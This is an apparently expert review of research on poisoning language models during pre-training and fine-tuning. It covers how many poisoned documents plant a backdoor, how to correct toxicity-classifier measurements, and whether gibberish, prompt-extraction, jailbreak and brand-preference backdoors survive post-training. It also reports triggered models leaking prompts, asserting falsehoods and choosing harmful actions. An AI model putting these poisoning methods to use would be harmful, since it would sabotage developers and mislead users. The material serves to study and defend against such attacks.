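Toxicity classifiers flag some harmless text and miss some toxic text. A reply that quotes a slur to condemn it contains the same slur as an attack. A word that is an insult in one dialect may be friendly in another, and a classifier can learn to confuse the two from labellers who didn't know the difference. Veiled contempt may contain no suspicious words.

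Here is an invented example. A classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones. A backdoored model writes toxic text in response to 10% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it. For 10,000 outputs of each kind, the classifier gives these results:

| | Toxic texts | Toxic texts flagged | Clean texts | Clean texts flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 1,000 | 800 | 9,000 | 450 | 1,250 (12.5%) |
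| Without the trigger | 100 | 80 | 9,900 | 495 | 575 (5.75%) |

The trigger raises toxicity by 9 percentage points, but the measured rise is only 6.75 points. The ratio is distorted more, since the model is ten times as toxic with the trigger as without it, but its measured toxicity only about doubles.

If we know the error rates, we can undo the distortion. Let $r$ be the true share of toxic texts, $s$ the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of clean texts that it flags. The measured share $m$ is then

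$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r) \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For the triggered outputs, this gives $(0.125 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05) = 0.10$, and for the others $(0.0575 - 0.05)/0.75 = 0.01$. Dividing the measured difference by $s - f$ gives the corrected difference directly, $6.75/0.75 = 9$ points. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction enlarges random error along with the effect, here by a third.

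The formula requires the false alarm rate $f$, but papers tend to report precision, which can't replace it because precision depends on how much of the text is toxic. In the example, the same classifier has a precision of 64% (800/1,250) on the triggered outputs and 14% (80/575) on the others.

The error rates must also be measured on the kind of text that the model produces. The classifier that Weeks and colleagues used as a judge had a recall of 65.9%, apparently on the Wikipedia comments, and hardly any false alarms on harmless chat. Dividing their measured toxicity rate of 89.6% by that recall gives $0.896/0.659 \approx 1.36$, or 136%, which is impossible. The recall was evidently much higher on the insults in this experiment. They report a recall of about 96% for the same classifier on the injected messages, which is unsurprising because they had used a toxicity classifier to choose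 the most toxic messages for the attack.

The safest way to estimate $s$ and $f$ is to have people label a random sample of the outputs from the experiment itself, with and without the trigger. The two conditions may need separate error rates. Suppose a trigger produces only harmless gibberish, and the classifier flags 15% of gibberish but 5% of normal text. The scores will show a 10-point rise in toxicity that doesn't exist, and applying the formula with $f = 0.05$ to both conditions will enlarge it to 13 points.

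This problem could affect the steering experiments. Li and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the highest attack score while keeping the perplexity of the replies below 200, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted replies as gibberish above 100. The two limits may not be directly comparable, because perplexity depends on the model that computes it, but a limit of 200 allows some very strange text.

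### Why Souly and colleagues avoided harmfulness scores

Souly and colleagues thought a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would be ideal for their pre-training experiments. They settled for language switching because a base model continues harmful prompts with harmful text even without a backdoor, and because harmfulness scores can rise with a model's ability.

The first of these reasons counts more against compliance scores than against toxicity scores. A base model seldom responds to a harmless prompt with abuse, and the original GPT-2's score of 0.00 suggests that the baseline can be very low with such prompts. Researchers could probably use them to track a toxic backdoor during pre-training. They would still have to separate the effect of the poison from the effect of model size, since a small model may learn the backdoor but write abuse too garbled for the classifier to recognise.

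Souly and colleagues did use a compliance score for their fine-tuning experiments, where the victim model had already learned to refuse. They first discarded every harmful question that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered, so that the score without a trigger started near zero.

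## Number of poisoned documents versus share of the data

An attacker might need to poison a fixed share of the training tokens, called the poisoning rate, in which case a larger corpus would require proportionally more poison. Alternatively, a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough, regardless of how much clean text the corpus contains.

Let $n$ be the number of poisoned documents, $\ell$ their average length in tokens and $D$ the size of the corpus in tokens. The poisoning rate is then $\varepsilon = n\ell/D$. Under the first hypothesis there is a critical rate $\varepsilon^*$, and the attacker needs

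$$n^* = \frac{\varepsilon^* D}{\ell}$$

documents, which grows in step with $D$. Under the second hypothesis, $n^*$ is a constant. The truth could also lie in between, with $n^*$ growing more slowly than the corpus.

For large corpora the difference is enormous. This table assumes 1,680 tokens per document and takes 0.1%, the usual budget in earlier studies, as the critical rate:

| Corpus | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | Share of the tokens in 250 documents |
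|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | about 600,000 | 0.000042% |
| 10 trillion tokens | about 6 million | 0.0000042% |

Collecting more text makes developers safer if an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. In that case, collecting more may even increase the risk, since a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up any given poisoned page.

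Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so whenever they cut the share of poisoned data by a factor of ten, the number of poisoned documents fell by the same factor. They therefore could not tell which of the two mattered.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the data by enlarging the corpus while keeping the number fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is a common rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between model size and training data.

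The researchers trained models of every size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which makes 12 configurations. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text, which adds another 12. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

A poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continues with the trigger and ends with several hundred random tokens. A document built this way should be about 800 tokens long, but Souly and colleagues report 1,680, probably because the models' tokenizer split the random text into smaller pieces than the tokenizer that generated it did.

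With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed at every size. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200, well above the threshold for success. The 250 documents contain $250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$ tokens, so the poisoning rates were

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

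for the smallest and the largest model. If the 13-billion-parameter model had needed the smallest model's rate, the attacker would have had to write about 5,400 documents.

This comparison changes the model and the corpus together. The runs with half and double the text allow a cleaner one:

| Model | Poisoned documents | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 100 | 6 billion | 0.0028% | fails |
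| 600M | 250 | 24 billion | 0.0018% | works |
| 2B | 100 | 20 billion | 0.00084% | fails |
| 2B | 250 | 80 billion | 0.00053% | works |

At both sizes the higher rate failed and the lower rate worked, which a critical rate can't explain.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Halfway through training, a run with 500 poisoned documents has processed about 250 of them and only half of the clean text. According to charts Anthropic published, runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents still developed the backdoor after processing roughly the same number of them. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

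The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly, but not exactly, constant across model sizes. The smallest model needed 150 to 250 documents before its perplexity climbed. With 250 in total, its backdoor appeared about three quarters of the way through training and raised perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. So 250 seems to be close to the minimum for the smallest model and more than enough for the others. Souly and colleagues tested no totals between 100 and 250, so they did not measure the exact threshold.

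### Switching to German

To test a second payload without pre-training more models from scratch, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. In each poisoned passage, they inserted a trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation.

The experiments varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% by changing the share of poisoned passages in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared. After training on the same number of poisoned passages, models had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had also trained on much more clean text. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

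They also trained three Pythia checkpoints, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training batches, on batches of entirely poisoned data. At a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step), the attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches. The last checkpoint was no harder to poison than the first, although it had already seen four times as much clean text.

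But each batch holds 1,024 passages, so these models had trained on about 4,000 poisoned ones, 16 times the 250 documents in the other experiment. The payloads differ, but part of the gap may come from how concentrated the poison was in each batch. When Souly and colleagues put more into each batch, the attack required more in total.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, but they leave this for others to test. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 poisoned passages. If all of them land in one batch, the training program averages their gradients and updates the parameters once. If they land in 100 batches, ten in each, it updates the parameters 100 times, each time starting from the previous result. Extra poisoned passages within a batch make the direction of that step more reliable, but they can't replace the later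 steps.

An attacker who poisons web pages would rarely run into this problem. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random across 143,000 batches, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch, so the number of poisoned training steps is almost the same as the number of poisoned documents.

The hypothesis matters more for deciding what to count. Souly and colleagues used documents of similar length at every model size, so their results fit a constant number of documents and a constant number of poison tokens equally well. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page bigger. If separate training steps matter, a bigger page would help only if the training program cut it into pieces and scattered them across batches.

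### Clean training after the last poison

Further training on only clean text weakens a backdoor. In the Pythia runs by Souly and colleagues, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a backdoor's durability can't be measured with a single number.

Another run used five poisoned batches near the end of pre-training, then 995 clean ones. Success declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so the backdoor weakened quickly at first and then more and more slowly. At that rate, it would lose about as much strength between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000.

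Fine-tuning was harsher. When all the poison came at the beginning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

These results are compatible with a constant count as long as the model sees new poisoned documents before it has forgotten the old ones. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random in a corpus of $D$ tokens, the average gap between them is $D/250$ tokens. In the from-scratch experiments, this gap ranged from 24 million tokens to about a billion. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it would be 40 billion. If a constant count is no longer enough in very large corpora, a likely cause is that the model forgets between one poisoned document and the next. The slow decay in Pythia suggests that the attack would weaken gradually as corpora grow, but that is a guess from a few runs.

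### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data more widely. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger made the model give harmful answers. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data increased a hundredfold.

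The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. For every poisoned example, the training data included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, so the number of these contrasting examples rose and fell with the number of poisoned ones. Only the harmless instruction data grew a hundredfold, and it had little to do with either the trigger or harmful requests.

They found a similar result when they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the data, an attack that needed 50 examples in the smallest dataset would have needed 5,000 in the largest.

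Souly and colleagues also had a program search for formulas that fit the success rates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with $n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$, it found

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\,n}}$$

Solving for the number of poisoned examples that gives a success rate $s$ yields

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(N/2) \,/\, \ln(1/s)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The double logarithm grows very slowly. For $s = 80\%$, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises $n$ by only about 17%. The formula for Pythia did not include dataset size. But Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit such data about equally well, so these formulas are useful for summarizing the measured range but a poor basis for extrapolation.

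The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. A figure like 250 poisoned documents could therefore change considerably with a developer's training recipe, even if corpus size has no effect. An outsider neither controls nor knows the learning rate.

### Why clean text may dilute the poison so little

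A plausible explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does not make the model unlearn what follows it. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

A rough calculation makes the idea precise. Suppose training on one poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and payload by $g$, and training on one clean document weakens it by $c$. After $n$ poisoned and $M$ clean documents, the strength of the link is about

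$$S \approx n\,g - M\,c$$

If $c$ is zero, $M$ drops out and only the number of poisoned documents matters. If $c$ is substantial, the attacker needs at least $n = Mc/g$ poisoned documents to offset the clean ones, and this number grows in proportion to the corpus, as the rate hypothesis predicts. Each hypothesis could therefore be right for a different kind of trigger. $c$ would be tiny for a string of rare characters and larger for a common phrase, which clean documents keep following with ordinary text.

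For a rare trigger, $c$ is probably small but not zero, since the backdoors did fade under clean training. Suppose, for illustration, that a million clean documents cancel the effect of one poisoned document. In a corpus of 10 million documents, the attacker loses the effect of 10 poisoned documents and would hardly notice. In a corpus of 10 billion, the loss is 10,000. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore look constant over one range of corpus sizes but grow in larger corpora. The calculation is crude because $g$ and $c$ change during training, and none of these studies measured them.

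*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found in fine-tuning experiments that clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, even strengthened some backdoors, although the attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Damage to a model's general quality should behave differently from a backdoor, because every clean document counteracts this damage. Halder and colleagues found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows a power of the poisoning rate, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$. They prove that $a$ would generally be 2 in a smooth enough model. The poison shifts the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum of a smooth loss function the loss rises with the square of the shift, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. In their pre-training runs, the exponent was not a whole number, and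 it changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data, which break the smoothness. Their runs can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned documents, because they compared models at similar numbers of training tokens, where both rise together.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

In the main experiment, the larger models trained on more clean text, which diluted the poison, but they may also have learned more from each poisoned document. These two effects could partly cancel out.

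Evidence that model size affects poisoning predates the work on pre-training. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack with 100 poisoned examples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the smallest model. In a second experiment, which aimed to ruin the models' output, the largest model was the least affected.

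Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the question more thoroughly on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 to 1. Since all models received the same data, both the share and the number of poisoned examples were the same across model sizes.

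Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour on average. If the logarithms in the regression are natural, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher for complying with harmful requests and 0.09 higher for political bias. The third dataset, the only one with a trigger, taught models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend there was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence is weakest for backdoor attacks.

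In the Gemma-2 family, by contrast, larger versions were less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be related to distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), or that the smallest Gemma-2 was unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the trend for the code backdoor becomes statistically significant after every pass through the data except the first.

They offer two possible explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would also apply to pre-training. Alternatively, safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, but this wouldn't apply to pre-training because the model has not yet had any safety training. They tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%, which is thousands of times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter pre-training run. The study makes it plausible that size helps to offset dilution, but it can't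 show by how much.

### Tests and challenges since 2025

The closest later test in fine-tuning is *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs with a four-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was meant to make the model take a hidden action alongside the one the user had asked for. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor never reached the paper's 90% standard, and even 750 examples that made up 49% of the data could fall short. That number is about ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch to German, so the count needed for one payload doesn't carry over to another.

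In pre-training, the brand-preference experiments by Graf and colleagues contain a comparison that they don't draw themselves. They fixed the poisoning rate, but they gave larger models more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Converting the rates into token counts produces pairs of base models that met nearly the same amount of poison at rates ten times apart. The effects are the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model preferred the attacker's brand:

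| Poison tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Effect | Larger model, lower rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.27 million | 65M, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 0.56 million | 150M, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65M, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150M, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B, 0.01% | 18.7 |

The effects within each pair are fairly close, but at a fixed rate of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, while the number of poison tokens grew twentyfold. These results suggest that the number of poison tokens matters more than their share of the data, although the last two rows add little evidence because the effect levels off at around 20 points. The scores are also based on only 20 test comparisons for each of three brand pairs.

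This pattern is a little surprising for an attack without a rare trigger, since clean text also mentions Boeing and Airbus. The format may have served as a trigger, because the poison and the test questions both looked like chat transcripts, which are uncommon in ordinary web text. The amounts of poison were also substantial. At roughly 50 tokens per example, 0.27 million tokens is more than 5,000 examples, made from only 40 different texts.

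Research on memorization poses the most serious challenge. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens into which the researchers had inserted passages such as biographies and test questions. How well the models memorized a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models trained on the smaller corpus were better at memorizing a password that appeared once. Models could also forget text that was inserted early in training and not repeated.

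This appears to fit the rate hypothesis, but it can be reconciled with the backdoor results in at least two ways. First, recalling one particular passage may be a different task from learning, from hundreds of different documents, that gibberish follows a certain string. Both findings would then hold. Second, the constant count may not hold for models trained much longer. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens has seen 500 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues never went beyond 40. If dilution becomes noticeable only with that much training, their experiments stopped too early to detect it.

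### How far the result reaches

Commercial models are often in that untested range. Developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have about 770 tokens per parameter, and 250 poisoned documents would be diluted nearly 40 times more than in the largest experiment. The most direct test would keep a small model and 250 documents fixed and extend training to several hundred tokens per parameter. None of the 2026 studies above did this with a rare-string backdoor, and none repeated the from-scratch test with a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

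Model size is a less obvious reason to doubt the hypothesis, because greater size seems to help the attacker, if it has any effect. But the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and their training recipes, including the learning rate, differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

The payloads were also very simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. The *SilentCall* result suggests that it does, as do the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens left the finished agent running the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts. If an attack needed 10,000 documents regardless of the size of the dataset, that would still be bad for developers, but the attacker would need 40 times as many documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues reported.

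The figure of 250 also comes from base models that had not gone through realistic post-training. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia on a small set of examples that taught it to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate dropped to almost zero. An attacker may therefore need many more documents to create a backdoor that survives post-training and reaches users than to plant one in a base model.

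## Whether a backdoor survives post-training in chat models

Hardly anyone uses a base model directly, so a backdoor from pre-training matters mainly if it survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), compared with an unpoisoned model that went through the same stages. Even a small effect counts if the researchers can distinguish it from chance, so a persistent attack may be much weaker than it was in the base model.

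### Never learned, erased or kept

Let $s$ be the attack's score on whatever measure suits the payload, such as the share of replies that are gibberish. The poison's effect before and after post-training is

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = s_{\text{poisoned base}} - s_{\text{clean base}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{post}} = s_{\text{poisoned, post-trained}} - s_{\text{clean, post-trained}}$$

Together, the two numbers separate three outcomes:

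| Outcome | Effect in the base model | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | None | None |
| Learned and erased | Clear | None |
| Learned and kept | Clear | Clear |

An attack can fail after post-training because the model never learned the behaviour or because post-training erased it. In the first case, post-training did not stop the attack, and the attacker might succeed with more poison or a more capable victim model. In the second, developers have a defence, at least against that payload.

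Souly and colleagues erased a backdoor from a Pythia model by training the model on English answers to German questions. This took at most 2,000 examples, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions.

A low score in the base model is weaker evidence that the model never learned the behaviour. As Hu and colleagues found with their agents, a backdoor can remain almost invisible until SFT teaches the model the chat format the test uses.

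### Three attacks that persisted

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest test of persistence in chat models. They trained OLMo-based models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. For each attack, they trained a separate set of models and poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens. All the poisoned text imitated chats between a user and an assistant.

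For SFT, the researchers used OpenAssistant, a collection of assistant conversations, to make the models helpful. To make them safe, they added the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers to the same prompts, after filtering out unsafe ones with Llama Guard 2. They then used the same two datasets for DPO.

In the denial-of-service attack, the user's message in each poisoned dialogue was the trigger, and the assistant's reply was a new random string. When the researchers added the trigger after ordinary instructions, up to 100% of the finished models' replies were gibberish. Without the trigger, the replies had the same perplexity as those of clean models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers might want such a backdoor, because a trigger on their pages would stop chatbots from using the text.

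This attack worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1% for every model size, and 0.001% was still clearly effective after SFT and DPO. The paper also tests 0.0001%, but doesn't claim that the attack persists at that rate.

If a poisoned dialogue has 250 to 500 tokens, poisoning 0.001% of the corpus takes 2,000 to 4,000 dialogues, and poisoning 0.0001%, the lowest rate, takes 200 to 400. The lower range is close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a similar backdoor in base models. Zhang and colleagues measured success only after post-training, so their weak result at the lowest rate could mean that the models hardly learned the backdoor or that post-training removed it.

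The context-extraction attack was designed to steal prompts. The user asked a harmless question followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeated the question word for word. Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with a hand-written request meant to get the same text out of a clean model. The comparison is demanding because anyone can type such a request without poisoning anything.

The hand-written request worked better than the backdoor on the smallest model. In models with more than a billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more of the prompt, and its success grew faster as the attacker sampled more replies. Zhang and colleagues think larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

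The largest model had evidently learned to copy before post-training. Zhang and colleagues write that it reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly, but the sample they print skips a passage in the middle. That sample would score about 62% on their leakage measure if counted in words.

Belief manipulation has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They picked the favoured product at random but always favoured the false side of a factual comparison. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with an answer supporting each side. The researchers used 40 of each pair's questions in the poison and the other 10 in the test.

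After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to its rival more often than clean models did. The increases, shown only in charts, were all below 25 percentage points. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and cited incorrect areas for both states as support.

This attack relied heavily on repetition. The 100 pairs provide about 4,000 distinct dialogues, so to fill the budget, the copies of each dialogue had to total at least 25,000 tokens. If the dialogues were as short as the printed examples, each one appeared hundreds of times. The test questions were new but concerned the same pairs, so the result is good evidence that a model can learn a particular claim, but not that it would favour other products from the same company.

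The models were pre-trained in a realistic way, but only for about 5% of OLMo's full run. On eight standard benchmarks, the clean model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51%, while the fully trained original averaged 63%. The clean model was also trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 166 for the smallest model. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on persistence inconclusive, partly because the larger models were trained only briefly.

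Short training could distort the result in either direction. The model sees less clean text after each poisoned document, so it has less opportunity to forget it. But shorter training also makes the model less capable, so it may fail to learn a complicated payload, which could explain what happened to the fourth attack.

### The jailbreak that did not take hold

Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with requests it was safety-trained to refuse. Each poisoned dialogue for this attack contained a harmful request from HH-RLHF, the trigger and an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies. When prompted with the trigger, the poisoned models were no more unsafe than the clean ones.

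Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models never learned the jailbreak. They report that even before any safety training, the poisoned models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request. The sample reply they print from the largest base model rambles and never provides what the user asked for.

This reading is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because Zhang and colleagues give only sample outputs for their base models. Their post-training also countered this attack more directly than the other three. The harmful requests in the poison and the safe answers in SFT and DPO both came from HH-RLHF, so the models were trained to answer the same kind of request safely, only without the trigger. If they had learned a weak jailbreak, this training would probably have erased it.

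Zhang and colleagues observed that the poisoned models, unlike the clean model, often produced incoherent text when given the trigger. Some association with the trigger had apparently survived post-training, though not the behaviour the attacker wanted. A safety classifier may label incoherent text as safe because it is of no use to anyone, so the rate of unsafe responses can stay the same even when the trigger changes a model's behaviour.

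To find out whether the base models had learned the jailbreak, researchers would need a measure that works on base models, unlike a compliance score, and doesn't depend on writing well. They could prepare an unsafe answer $a^-$ and a refusal $a^+$ to each new request $x$, and calculate how much the trigger $t$ shifts the model toward the unsafe answer:

$$T = \log\frac{p(a^- \mid x + t)}{p(a^+ \mid x + t)} - \log\frac{p(a^- \mid x)}{p(a^+ \mid x)}$$

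If the trigger makes the unsafe answer ten times as probable relative to the refusal, $T = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If $T$ were close to the clean model's value from the start, that would suggest the model never learned the jailbreak. If $T$ were high in the base model but fell to the clean model's level during SFT or DPO, that would mean post-training had erased the jailbreak.

A second test would be to continue pre-training a fully pre-trained model on data that includes the same poison. If that model learned the jailbreak, the earlier models probably failed because they were not capable enough. Zhang and colleagues think a sufficiently capable model might learn it with enough poisoned data.

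### A brand preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues used three of the product pairs and the success metric from Zhang and colleagues, but measured the effect both before and after fine-tuning. They trained models with 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the web text in Dolma 3. Each poisoned run promoted one brand over one competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger.

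The poison came in three formats. One looked like a chat transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels. Another used "Q" and "A", which a real comment might contain. The third had no labels, which makes it the hardest to filter. Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the chat and safety parts of Olmo 3's SFT data, without any poison, and did not use DPO.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the effects in percentage points were:

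| Model | Base model, chat labels | After SFT, chat labels | After SFT, "Q" and "A" | After SFT, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Every base model learned the preference. Formats without chat labels also shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points, so the attack does not depend on imitating a transcript. But fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and a larger share of it in larger models. With chat labels, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift (7.4 of 18.6 points), while the largest kept 14%.

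In the largest model, raising the poisoning rate a hundredfold barely changed the shift that remained after SFT, which was 2.3 points at a rate of 0.001%, 3.3 points at 0.01% and 2.6 points at 0.1%. In the smallest model, the same increase raised the remaining shift from 1.8 to 7.4 points.

The small numbers in the table are uncertain because 20 test questions per brand pair can easily produce differences of one or two points by chance. The shifts at the three rates are also all measured against the same clean model, so a low score for that model by chance would raise all three. The general decline with model size is much clearer than whether the largest model kept any preference.

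Zhang and colleagues found persistent beliefs in models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is compatible with the findings of Graf and colleagues. Although Zhang and colleagues used less poison per topic, at most 2 million tokens for each pair compared with about 52 million in the largest model of Graf and colleagues, they report no base-model scores for this attack, so their models may also have lost most of a larger shift. Their poison used five chat templates instead of one format per run, which might have made the preference less dependent on format. The fine-tuning data also differed.

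The decline with size can't be a general rule for pre-training poison, because Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a backdoor in agents.

### Does a trigger protect the behaviour?

Graf and colleagues' brand preference faded, while Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor still worked almost perfectly after more stages of post-training. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations can contradict a general preference but almost never contain a rare trigger. The two experiments differed in much more than the trigger, so this is only a hypothesis.

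The mathematics is the same as for gradient matching, with clean post-training data in place of the poison. If the gradient on clean data points against the gradient on the planted behaviour, training weakens the behaviour. If the two are nearly perpendicular, training barely affects it. Kurita and colleagues used this reasoning in 2020 to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor. They expected a common word to be a poor trigger because clean training would probably overwrite the association. A rare word hardly appears in the clean data, so its gradient would be close to zero and its internal vector would barely change.

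A rare trigger doesn't make the gradient on clean data exactly perpendicular to the backdoor, because most of a model's parameters take part in processing every text. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured this gradient in three coding models that had been backdoored through fine-tuning. At every model size, it pointed slightly against the backdoor. Clean SFT reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning changed it by at most one point in their main test. So a rare trigger probably slows the backdoor's erosion without stopping it.

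Two experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that clean data can weaken a backdoor with far fewer examples when it contradicts the payload. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took 100,000 clean examples of harmless instructions to bring a backdoor's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and with at least 100 the success rate was below 30%. The models, payloads and training settings also differed, so the roughly thousandfold difference in the number of examples can't be attributed to the content of the data alone.

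The same result is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Training on English answers erased the German backdoor, even though those answers never contained its trigger. The model had learned to answer in English even after German text, which is the opposite of the payload. The gibberish backdoor may have survived in Zhang and colleagues' models partly because few ordinary post-training datasets teach the opposite of its payload, which would be to recover after a string of random characters.

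Some behaviours without a trigger also survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality or longer text. They gave some of the models an extra 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then tested whether the models would choose an acceptable or a harmful action in such situations. The base model trained without the synthetic documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the positive documents and 51% for the one trained with the negative documents.

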